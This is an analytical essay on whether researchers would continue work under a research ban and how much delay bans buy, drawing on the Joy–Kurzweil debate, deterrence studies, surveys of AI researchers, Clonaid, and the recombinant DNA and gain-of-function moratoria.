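# Would committed researchers keep working on a banned technology, and how much delay would a research ban still buy?

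## The argument that a ban drives research underground

A research ban is a legal prohibition on a kind of research, backed by penalties. People call for one when they think a technology would do so much harm that nobody should develop it, or at least not yet. They have called for bans on research into human cloning, biological weapons and self-replicating machines, and in 2026 legislators introduced bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

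A common objection is that a ban would miss the people it most needs to stop. Committed researchers would continue in secret or move abroad, law-abiding ones would quit, and those who remained would develop the technology almost on schedule. This objection combines several claims, and someone could accept most of them and still think a ban worthwhile.

### Kinds of restriction

People often use "ban" for weaker measures. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 is a research ban in the full sense, because a scientist who uses up a human embryo in research can go to prison for up to three years. A moratorium is a temporary halt that researchers agree among themselves or an authority imposes. In July 1974, a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the risks better. A funding restriction withholds public money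 from research that remains legal, as when President George W. Bush in 2001 limited federal support for embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. A dual-use control, such as the American requirement for a licence to export some encryption software, restricts goods, software or knowledge that have both civilian and harmful uses.

These measures differ widely in how much research they leave lawful. Research goes underground when people continue it in breach of a ban and hide it from those who enforce the ban. An American biologist who made new stem cell lines with private money in 2002 broke no federal law, so that work is not evidence of research going underground.

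Delay is the difference between when a technology arrives with a ban and when it would have arrived without one. If a machine would have appeared in 2040 and a ban pushes it to 2052, the delay is twelve years, even though the ban didn't prevent the machine from being built. Nobody can observe both dates, so any figure for delay rests on a guess, and two people can agree on what happened under a ban and still disagree about how long it delayed the technology.

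### Joy's proposal and its critics

The current form of the objection goes back to the dispute over *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy 2000), an essay that Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms) share a danger that earlier weapons lacked, because their products can copy themselves. Building a nuclear bomb had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials, so individuals or small groups could cause accidents and abuses that only states could have caused before.

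Joy rejected some other ways out. Leaving Earth would not help most people, and the troubles might follow the emigrants. A defensive shield, such as a swarm of tiny machines acting as an immune system for the biosphere, might attack the biosphere itself. That left relinquishment, Joy's term for limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Relinquishment is broader than a research ban, since it can also be voluntary. Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. According to Joy, the United States had realised that such weapons would take an enormous effort to create and that rogue states or terrorists could then copy them easily.

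Joy did not expect enforcement to be simple. He wrote that verification gets harder as the forbidden activity becomes less distinct from the legitimate one. In 1945 civilian and military nuclear work were reasonably easy to separate, and radioactivity from a test was easy to detect, but companies with trade secrets to protect do most of the work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering online activity as well as laboratories. He also wanted scientists and engineers to take an ethical oath and be willing to report colleagues. He called the problem difficult but solvable.

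The best-known reply came from Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose conversation in a hotel bar in 1998 had set off Joy's worries. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real and said he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he rejected giving up whole fields. He wrote that abandoning broad areas of technology would push them underground, where "development would continue unimpeded by ethics or regulation". The less stable and less responsible practitioners, such as terrorists, would then have a monopoly on the deadly expertise.

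This argument rests on Kurzweil's view that nanotechnology is the result of a long trend toward making everything smaller. Many separate projects contribute to that trend for different reasons, so there is no single programme for a government to close. He also thought that competition made the work an economic necessity and that the sick had a claim on its benefits. But he supported relinquishment "at the right level", which he called fine-grained. One example was a proposed guideline under which nanotechnologists would give up building physical devices that can replicate in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-replicating devices that carry their own replication instructions, which would instead have to come from a secure central server. Kurzweil does not explain why a narrow ban wouldn't also drive research underground. Presumably it leaves researchers plenty of legal work,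 so fewer have a reason to hide.

The Extropy Institute, an organisation of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits), had already put the point more harshly in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published within weeks of Joy's article. It put the chance of a worldwide agreement at practically zero, because six billion people would not give up technologies that promised them medical benefits and military strength, and governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading even though those are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. The Institute argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than useless, since it would disarm the responsible and leave the power with people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". It expected the less cautious to refuse even Kurzweil's narrow version, so it wanted open societies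 to develop the technology faster, and the defences along with it.

Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, gave the most extreme version of this argument in an interview of 27 June 2000 with *Ubiquity*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* quotes him as saying that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". He added that if it is 99.99 percent effective, the 0.01 percent who ignore it will be the ones who develop the technology. His view of defence helps explain this position. Foresight Institute's *Merkle in Spectrum* excerpts an opinion piece in which he argued that measures against deliberate abuse work best when they rest on a clear understanding of the technology, and suggested that nanotechnology might itself identify and block attacks. On this view, responsible people who had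 never studied nanotechnology would lack the means to block those attacks.

James Hughes, a policy scholar at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, argued in 2001 that outlawing a technology only makes it move to other countries, according to *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015). This is a claim about displacement, in which restricted work shifts to another place, funder, name or level of secrecy instead of ending. It differs from Kurzweil's claim because a laboratory that moves to a country where its work is legal doesn't have to hide and can go on hiring and publishing as usual.

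Hughes (2007) later made a fuller case in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, which accepted Joy's fears but said that technology moratoria "cannot and will not be implemented". He argued that states had never managed to prohibit nuclear or biological technology completely, because each has beneficial uses. A full ban would also stop the defensive research that a country needs when others cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after the 1972 convention. Hughes still wanted dangerous technology regulated, through international agencies with surveillance powers and sanctions that could extend to military force. Although he thought prohibition was hopeless, he allowed that professional self-regulation can provide "crucial time" for writing global rules, especially when the leading countries also limit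 exports.

The two camps were closer than the tone of their debate in 2000 suggests. Hughes recalls that in 2005 Kurzweil and Joy wrote a joint piece in the *New York Times* condemning the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus genome and calling for international agreements to limit such publications. Both men were willing to restrict some knowledge, but they disagreed about how much of a field could be restricted.

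### The verdict of the 2015 survey

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed proposed responses to the risk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) causing a catastrophe. They defined AGI as AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. They concluded that relinquishment, or giving up the technology, was not a viable class of proposals. They knew of no case in which people had successfully given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI "for good", and they saw no theoretical reason to expect future attempts to do better.

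Sotala and Yampolskiy reached this conclusion partly by examining the environmental writer Bill McKibben's examples of technologies that societies had given up: seafaring in China in the 1400s, firearms in Japan in the 1600s, and, in the West, the pesticide DDT, the ozone-destroying chemicals known as CFCs, and genetically modified crops. They replied that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes while AGI probably has none, and that American farmers grow modified crops widely.

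The standard in these answers is permanence. If Japan did without guns from the 1600s until modern times, as McKibben's example supposes, the case still fails Sotala and Yampolskiy's test, even though it would be a very large success as a delay. Their verdict on whether a society can renounce a general technology forever leaves open how many years a ban might gain. In the same survey, they noted that states had brought many technologies under international regulation. They also said they generally supported regulating AGI research, despite great difficulties, because an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes.

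### The argument in premises

Put together from these sources, the argument needs four premises:

1. Some researchers will continue after the ban.
2. They will have the means to continue.
3. Nobody will stop them.
4. They will reach the technology nearly as soon as it would have come anyway, or it will be more dangerous when they do.

From these it follows that the ban buys little delay or leaves the work in worse hands.

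The premise that some researchers will continue would be true if only a handful did. The clearest candidates are ideologically motivated researchers, who believe a technology ought to exist and would work on it without pay, career reward or approval. The critics also had other motives in mind. Kurzweil stressed economic gain, and the Extropy Institute added military advantage. Joy himself gave an example that supports the critics. The physicists at Los Alamos began work on the atomic bomb because they feared Hitler would get one, but they continued after Germany's defeat had removed that reason. Joy attributed this mainly to momentum.

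Joy again makes the strongest case that a determined group would have the means to continue. If knowledge alone is enough, closing the laboratories takes little away from such a group. This is awkward for him, because the feature that made the new technologies frightening also makes a ban on them hard to enforce. Some technologies require more than knowledge. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite an argument by the writer Gwern Branwen that progress in computer chips depends on a few expensive, centralised factories, which regulators could easily target and nobody could build in secret.

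Researchers can evade a ban by working undetected or by working where it does not apply, and Hughes worried about both. He wrote that dangerous biological or nanotechnological research can fit into very small premises, and that the idea of a "facility" is irrelevant for AI, so inspectors would have to watch the global information infrastructure instead. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less sure that AI research could be hidden. They reported the view that AGI is much easier to develop unnoticed than a nuclear weapon, but noted that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even modest surveillance might detect.

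Together, these three premises establish only that there is some remaining effort, meaning the share of the pre-ban research effort that continues after the ban. The objection's claims about what that effort achieves rest on the fourth premise, which joins a claim about timing and a claim about danger with an "or". Either claim can be true without the other. A terrorist cell might develop the technology after a ban has delayed it by thirty years, or a ban might cause no delay and leave the work with people just as careful as before. An opponent of bans who loses on timing in a debate can therefore fall back on danger, and vice versa.

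Merkle and Kurzweil need very different versions of this premise. Merkle's rule implies that a ban that stops 9,999 of a field's 10,000 researchers is "not effective at all". That is true only if the one remaining researcher would finish at about the same time as the whole field would have, or if the years gained are worth nothing. For the rule to hold in general, one of these conditions must be met at every level of remaining effort above zero.

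Merkle's fourth premise is very hard to believe as a claim about speed. It is more plausible if a single release of a self-replicating machine could ruin everything, because then whether anyone ever builds one matters far more than when. Merkle would still have to show that the years of delay are of no use to anybody. His view of defence is meant to show this, since people who have given up studying a technology cannot use the extra time to prepare against it. The premise therefore depends on what kind of harm the technology does and on whether defenders need to build it themselves. It would not automatically apply to a technology that does its damage gradually, or to one that people can prepare against by other means.

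Kurzweil's argument rests on a much weaker claim than Merkle's. He objects to abandoning broad areas of research, where he expects many projects to survive, and his main concern is who would run them. Those projects could be "unimpeded by ethics or regulation" and still be slower, poorer and more isolated than an open laboratory. He can also accept a narrow ban that a few people break, whereas Merkle's rule, taken literally, would rule out even the guideline against machines that replicate in the wild, because somebody would ignore it. A single historical case in which a ban gained useful time even though some people broke it would refute Merkle's rule as a general claim about bans, but it wouldn't refute Kurzweil's argument. Testing his argument requires finding out, for each ban, who carried on and what they were able to do.

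## Who would keep working, and why

A few stubborn people would be enough to make the first premise true, so the important question is how many researchers would continue after a ban. That number depends on what researchers get out of their work and how much of that a ban would take away.

### What a ban takes away

An ordinary research job gives a scientist a salary, publications, colleagues who understand the work, and social respectability. A ban can take all of these away before police make any arrests. Whether the scientist then stops depends largely on their motive for doing the research.

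People who do research for profit would mostly stop or move, since few investors will put money into a crime. Drug dealers can operate without investors by selling a small product secretly for cash, but developers of an expensive technology usually can't. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One interviewee, a startup founder, pointed out that the leading AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. A company probably couldn't do that with an illegal product, although it might move to a country where the product is legal.

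People who do research to build a career need their work to be public. A doctoral student can't submit a thesis based on illegal research, and a professor can't describe an illegal experiment in a grant application. Most of their skills carry over to related topics, so they would usually lose less by switching topics than by continuing in secret.

The effect of curiosity is harder to predict. Curious people may work without a salary, and no law can stop them from thinking about a forbidden problem at home. But they usually want to run the experiment and tell somebody the answer, and they have plenty of legal puzzles to choose from. Joy thought momentum kept the Los Alamos physicists working after Germany's defeat, but they had a running laboratory full of colleagues. Closing it would presumably have removed much of that momentum.

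Scientists who work for a state may lose nothing by continuing banned research. If a government secretly breaks a ban, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons, its scientists keep their salaries and colleagues, and their superiors may treat them as patriots. The government that should arrest them is their employer, so the ban affects them only if other countries can put pressure on that government. Whether they keep working therefore depends little on their own courage or conviction.

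That leaves researchers motivated by ideology, who would miss the salary and respectability but never did the work for either. Fellow believers may even admire them more for breaking the law. Some of the chemists who made LSD after governments outlawed it fit this description. But these researchers would still need to earn a living, and someone who works on a banned project at night after a day job gets less done than someone with a laboratory and a grant.

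Most people have several of these motives at once, and a ban filters researchers by motive. Suppose, hypothetically, that a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 are true believers, and that 40 of the believers and 10 of the others carry on after a ban. Believers go from 5 percent of the field to 80 percent, even though their number falls, and the field loses 95 percent of its people. Kurzweil's fear that a ban leaves the work with the least responsible people is about this change in the field's makeup. The speed of the work depends more on the drop in the number of researchers.

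### What deterrence research can and can't tell us

Criminologists distinguish the certainty of punishment, meaning how likely it is, from its severity. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the evidence on both in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, summarised his review in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which calls the certainty of getting caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

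In a later book chapter, *Deterrence*, Nagin narrowed the claim to the certainty of being caught. One explanation he offered is that people who are arrested can lose the respect of family and friends, their social standing and their livelihood, whatever a court does afterwards. He thought these losses might be far greater than the legal penalties. Scientists seem especially exposed to them, because their careers depend on reputation and an arrest could shut them out of legal research too.

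Nagin's chapter rests its view of prison on five studies that he found convincing:

- In a randomised trial, the threat of imminent imprisonment, even for a short time, gave people a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines.
- Under California's "three strikes" law, people one conviction away from a sentence of 25 years or more had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people who were two convictions away.
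- Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect.
- Two studies of young people found no convincing drop in offending when they reached the age at which adult courts could try them.

He concluded from these that lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence, if any, while lengthening a short one can matter. In a 2013 review for economists, Nagin also reported that studies of police presence consistently find a deterrent effect. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving published a separate review of experiments and natural experiments on how much the prospect of prison deters people at current levels of punishment. Most of the studies suggested that the answer is "not much".

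Most of these studies compare one punishment with a harsher one for acts that were already crimes, so critics of bans can't readily apply them to a new research ban, which introduces a penalty where there was none. Nagin's account suggests that introducing a penalty deters far more than increasing it, and that a government would do better to spend money on finding illegal laboratories than to threaten their owners with life in prison. A review published by NSI (2024), an American research company, similarly ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

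There are reasons to think that a convinced person responds less. In the usual economic model of crime, a person breaks the law when

*b* > *p* × *c*

where *b* is the benefit they expect, *p* is the chance of punishment and *c* is its total cost to them, including lost standing. Someone who thinks that a technology will save a billion lives has an enormous *b*. If their friends share the belief, *c* may be lower as well, because an arrest will not embarrass them in front of the people they care about.

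This is deduced from a model, and the five studies can't confirm it because they dealt with people who owed fines, repeat offenders, gun crime and teenagers. Someone who breaks a law on principle may behave quite differently. The model also gives defenders of bans some support. A believer benefits only if the project works, so *b* shrinks as success becomes less likely, and people who don't fear prison may still give up when they can't get the equipment.

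Prison can also stop people it doesn't frighten, by holding them. But Nagin and his colleagues concluded that, compared with punishments outside prison, a prison term either has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it. A convinced researcher might well resume the work after release.

### Scientists under political attack

In *The Chilling Effect*, sociologist Joanna Kempner (2008) studied scientists who faced a much milder threat than prison, a controversy over research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the idea by two votes. That October a congressional staffer accidentally sent the NIH a list of more than 250 other grants, mostly for research on sexual behaviour and drug use. The Traditional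 Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed all the grants, defended them and took back no money.

Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers between October 2005 and June 2006, for about an hour each. She then sent a survey to all 162 people whose grants the critics had singled out, and 82 replied.

| Response to the controversy | Share of the 82 |
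|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from grant titles and abstracts | 51% |
| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% |
| Reframed studies to make them less politically sensitive | 7% |
| Became more likely to seek money outside the NIH | 25% |
| Became more committed to finishing and publicising the research | about 10% |

These groups overlap. According to Kempner's abstract, a quarter eliminated entire topics, but that figure seems to combine the 17 percent who dropped studies with the 7 percent who reframed them. Four people made bigger changes. Two took research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country, and one left academic research.

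Both sides of the argument over bans can use these results. Seventeen percent gave up studies although nobody had lost a grant or faced arrest, and real penalties would presumably stop many more. But half of the researchers carried on and made their work harder to recognise. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Kempner observed that this made it hard to check whether the NIH was funding less research on sexuality, because a keyword search would miss the disguised grants. A government that tried to enforce a ban by reading grant applications would have the same trouble.

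The researchers who became more determined are the closest in the survey to ideologically motivated ones. They also censored themselves, though some called their place on the list a "badge of honor". Committed researchers still needed the NIH. Of the 82, 74 had already applied to it for another grant, and in interviews they explained that only federal grants could pay for projects on the scale they wanted.

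The percentages are a weak guide to how researchers would respond to a ban. People were recalling decisions from two or three years earlier, and about half of those invited did not answer the survey. Three declined because they feared the data might be subpoenaed, while eight were eager to take part, so nonresponse could have biased the results in either direction. Kempner said that the study couldn't demonstrate cause and effect. Most importantly, everyone in the study could legally continue their research, so rewording a grant application to keep a project going doesn't show that a researcher would commit a crime for it.

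Some Swedish researchers interviewed for *Coping with an antagonistic climate* faced campaigns by opponents of environmental policy, and expecting a backlash delayed publication. But one interviewee thought scientists should be happy about such attacks, because "when we are denied, that means that we are relevant".

### Clonaid

Clonaid is an example of how believers with money and a plan can still fail to produce anything. Claude Vorilhon, who calls himself Raël and leads a religion centred on extraterrestrials, founded the company in 1997 to clone human beings, which Raëlians regard as a first step toward immortality. Brigitte Boisselier, a chemist with two doctorates, became its scientific director and lost her job at the gas company Air Liquide after the press reported her role. In her case, at least, losing a respectable career freed her to work on cloning full-time.

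Clonaid had some advantages. Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton, noted that a religious group in favour of cloning would easily find women willing to carry the embryos. The head of a rival company said that anyone could find directions for cloning a human in the published literature. Mark Hunt, a former state legislator from West Virginia who wanted to clone his dead infant son, put about $500,000 into a laboratory.

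In the spring of 2001, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected that laboratory, a rented room in a former high school in Nitro, West Virginia. The equipment was excellent, but the inspectors found inadequate research records and a graduate student extracting egg cells from the ovaries of slaughtered cows. Hunt made an agreement with the FDA not to clone his son in the United States.

On 27 December 2002 Boisselier announced that a cloned girl named Eve had been born somewhere outside the country. She produced neither the child nor a DNA sample. Clonaid offered independent tests, then withdrew the offer, saying the parents feared losing the child after a Florida lawyer asked a court to appoint a guardian. By February 2003 the company was claiming five cloned babies, but it never proved that any of them existed.

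Clonaid's case is weak evidence about how bans work. Congress had not explicitly banned human cloning, and some of its members doubted that the FDA had the authority to stop it. The Raëlians failed, but a good laboratory might have failed too, since nobody else had publicly cloned a human baby. But the case does show why the number of believers is a poor measure of the danger they pose, because Boisselier stayed committed after losing her job and the project still had no visible result.

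### People who want machines to succeed humanity

Some people in AI hold beliefs that sound as if they could survive a ban. In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, described two future camps. "Cosmists" want to build godlike machines, or "artilects", even though these might wipe out humanity, and "Terrans" want to stop them. De Garis expected the Cosmists to fight rather than obey, leading to a "gigadeath" war that would kill billions. But he was predicting how a movement would behave decades later, so his forecast is weak evidence of how any AI researcher working today would respond to a ban.

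Richard Sutton is much more central to the field, as a founder of reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward. Introducing a 2023 talk, Sutton wrote that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, favours developing technology as fast as possible. Its founders wrote that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen instead argued for speed for the sake of human welfare. Andreessen wrote that people would die if AI were slowed, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

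Nobody mentions working in secret or going to prison in these statements. The speakers took no legal risk in making them, and it would be a mistake to treat them as promises to break the law. Someone who thinks succession is inevitable can leave it to others and stay out of jail. Andreessen's moral argument gives a person more reason to act, but a rich investor who accepts it might find lobbying against the ban more useful than breaking it.

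Unlike Clonaid's staff, believers in AI often work where the skills and equipment are. Researchers at the leading companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for those companies. Belief here seems to mean expecting AI to transform the world, not wanting it to replace people. Of the 25 interviewees, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Belief in the power of AI can even lead someone to support a ban. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton signed an October 2025 statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

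### What AI researchers think of bans

Hinton is probably in the minority. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report published in March 2025. About 70 percent opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence until there were ways to control it fully, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the majority as people who either didn't support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. These objections are very different, because someone who thinks a halt can't be enforced might still obey it.

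The 70 percent may also come from fewer than 475 people. AAAI (2025) reported that about a third of respondents chose to answer its questions on robots and other AI with a physical body. Of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety, about 61 percent favoured regulation as a way to make AI safer, so opposing a halt doesn't imply opposing all rules.

Researchers can oppose a ban on a technology without caring much whether anyone builds it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers about AI that could have experiences of its own. On average, they disagreed that governments should ban it, with a mean of −0.91 on a scale where negative numbers mean disagreement. But they averaged 0.06 on whether developers should actively try to build it, which is indistinguishable from neutral. Superintelligence might be different, since many more researchers are working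 toward it.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build artificial general intelligence and found little consensus, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted took part, so the split may not represent AI experts as a whole. Those who wanted it soon tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 out of 5, while those who answered "never" averaged 1.8. Many of those who want it soon apparently think the technology is controllable. They might change their minds if they saw evidence that it isn't, whereas a Cosmist has already accepted the loss of control.

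The largest of these surveys, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent gave an answer about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. This suggests that few researchers would start out with the fear that motivates a ban on superintelligence, though some of the other 97 percent may also take the risk seriously, since each person could name only one worry.

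In interviews by Field and colleagues, participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. A researcher at a leading company said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following such rules, and another feared that a ban on future progress would do active harm. Many of the sceptics preferred requiring companies to report what they were doing. However, researchers who dislike a law may still obey it, and none of these surveys measured what share would break it.

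### The 99.9 percent guess

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide ban. In *Why a research ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that a law against publishing better AI algorithms "would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and almost every company, and that police and intelligence agencies could then deal with the remaining 0.1 percent. They concede that some people might start an underground network to share results, and that some in the industry who already say humanity should be killed by AIs "might do their best to drive forward".

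The number is a guess by Yudkowsky and Soares, who cite no survey or past ban to support it. They argue only that most people don't do extremely illegal things that upset international law enforcement. The guess is also about publishing, so a researcher who stops publishing but keeps working would count as deterred, although an unpublished algorithm helps far fewer people than a published one.

The 99.9 percent figure also depends on which people it refers to. It would mean little for the general population, because almost nobody would publish a new AI algorithm anyway. If it refers to AI researchers, then in a field of 100,000, 100 would keep working. At 95 percent, 5,000 would. Neither the surveys nor Nagin's work shows which percentage is closer to the truth.

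Merkle used nearly the same arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion, dismissing even a ban 99.99 percent effective. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the holdouts to be few, poorly funded and on the run. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a few people can achieve, and counting them more precisely wouldn't settle it.

Their guess also depends on two conditions. They expect research to slow "immensely" if governments track down underground networks as seriously as they would track someone enriching uranium in a garage, and if the public widely understands the danger. In Nagin's terms, the first condition raises the chance of getting caught and the second makes an arrest more socially damaging, so the guess relies on the kinds of deterrence with the best evidence. The second condition looks harder to meet among researchers. If few of them see superintelligence as the main danger of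 AI, a colleague arrested for working on it might get sympathy, and perhaps some quiet help.

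## How researchers have behaved under moratoria

Scientists' behavior during real moratoria is better evidence than what they say in interviews. Since the 1970s, they have stopped or restricted several lines of biological research, sometimes voluntarily and sometimes because a government cut off funding. Almost everyone seems to have complied, and the few who didn't had reasons that don't fit the usual picture of a fanatic.

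### Gene splicing, 1974–77

In 1973, biologists at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) worked out how to join a gene from one organism to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide. The result is called recombinant DNA. Some of their colleagues wondered what would happen if a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus escaped from a laboratory.

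Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, and in July the group published the appeal for a moratorium. The appeal had no legal force. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, it covered only the experiments that looked most dangerous: those with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Biologists could continue most other work.

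Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this first voluntary moratorium in the history of science as "universally observed". Companies seem to have stopped too. Irving Johnson, who led research at the drug maker Eli Lilly, recalled that Lilly halted its work until after the conference that Berg's group had called for. Lilly sold insulin, so it had an obvious commercial interest in getting bacteria to make it.

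That conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, so the halt lasted about seven months. The participants agreed to replace it with safety precautions that became stricter as the risk of an experiment rose. In June 1976 the NIH turned this approach into guidelines for the researchers it funded. Under one rule, they could use a plasmid only after the NIH had certified it as safe enough.

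The best-known breach came within a year. Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977 using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Peter Seeburg, another young researcher there, used the same plasmid to clone the rat growth hormone gene. William Rutter, who ran Ullrich's laboratory, discussed the problem with the NIH's deputy director and recommended destroying the bacteria, which Ullrich did on 19 March. The NIH certified a different plasmid on 18 April, and Ullrich repeated the work with it, although it was harder to work with and less safe than the first.

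On 23 May, Rutter and a colleague announced the cloned gene at a press conference but did not mention the first attempt. The public learned of it that autumn because Nicholas Wade, a reporter for the journal *Science*, had started asking questions. An NIH official later complained that the agency had learned of the breach only when Wade called. The agency's deputy director had discussed the matter with Rutter in March, but the news had apparently not spread within the agency.

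A Senate subcommittee questioned the scientists, but Congress passed no law on recombinant DNA. The NIH loosened its guidelines over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that the experiment had created no hazard and that the researchers claimed to have destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. Everett Mendelsohn, a historian of science at Harvard, told the paper that preventing a similar breach at the university depended "totally on the self-regulation of the scientific community".

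This was a small offence. Ullrich and Seeburg used a tool too early, in a race with other laboratories to clone a valuable gene, and nobody involved objected to the guidelines on principle. But several people at UCSF had known about the breach for months before an outsider exposed it. In 1974 and 1975 there had been no certification rule to break and no inspector to check for violations. The claim of universal compliance therefore rests on the absence of reported violations.

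### Viruses that spread more easily

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new kinds of host. Virologists use it to work out which natural strains might start a pandemic and to prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic, and the research has been halted three times.

| Period | Who called the halt | What it covered |
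|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to January 2013 | 39 influenza researchers | Their own experiments to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals |
| October 2014 to December 2017 | The US government | New federal money for gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses |
| Since May 2025 | President Donald Trump | Federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research on any pathogen |

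The 2012 halt followed an uproar over two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. Each had produced a form of H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets. The two men and 37 colleagues promised to stop for 60 days so that governments could discuss the risks, and then kept the halt going for a year. No breach has come to light. The signatories included the leaders of the laboratories best able to do the experiments, so few people outside the pledge could have done them. But the two teams had already finished the disputed experiments, and they published their results during the halt, so they gave up only the follow-up work.

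In 2014, after what The Scientist described as "a handful of biosafety lapses at federal research facilities", the government stopped funding new studies without waiting for the virologists to agree. It asked researchers who already had money to pause voluntarily. Privately funded work remained legal. The NIH initially stopped 21 projects and later let ten of them resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when a new review system took over, but Fouchier and Kawaoka did not get approval to restart their bird flu experiments until about a year later. Their line of research, at two of the world's leading laboratories, lost roughly four years in total.

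#### Did the work move to China?

Some critics say that the 2014 pause displaced this research to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and they have some evidence. The NIH was funding EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan institute over five years. During the pause, scientists in Wuhan combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. The NIH told Congress in October 2021 that mice infected with one combined virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. In 2024 Lawrence Tabak, the NIH's principal deputy director, agreed that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term, though not in the sense the regulations used.

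The dates do not fit the theory well, because the NIH awarded the EcoHealth grant in the spring of 2014, months before the pause. The Wuhan group had been collecting bat coronaviruses for about a decade, because the bats live in China. The pause also applied to federal money spent abroad, so sending an NIH project to Wuhan would not have avoided it. NIH staff reviewed the project in 2016 and decided that the pause didn't cover it. They had also allowed Ralph Baric's laboratory at the University of North Carolina to finish a similar experiment with a combined coronavirus.

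This history shows most clearly that the NIH read its own pause narrowly, both at home and in China. To show that the pause pushed research abroad, a critic would need to find a project that an American laboratory dropped because of the pause and that someone abroad then picked up. The EcoHealth grant is not such a project. Chinese scientists with Chinese money may still have taken up questions that Americans had left alone, but American grant records would not reveal that. Whether the research in Wuhan had anything to do with the origin of covid is a separate dispute.

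#### The pause that began in 2025

In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to write a permanent policy. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a policy and that there were signs the NIH, which was supposed to carry out the order, was still paying for risky work on viruses. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had briefly advised the NIH on the rules, said there had been "a promise to deliver these policies" and called the failure very disappointing.

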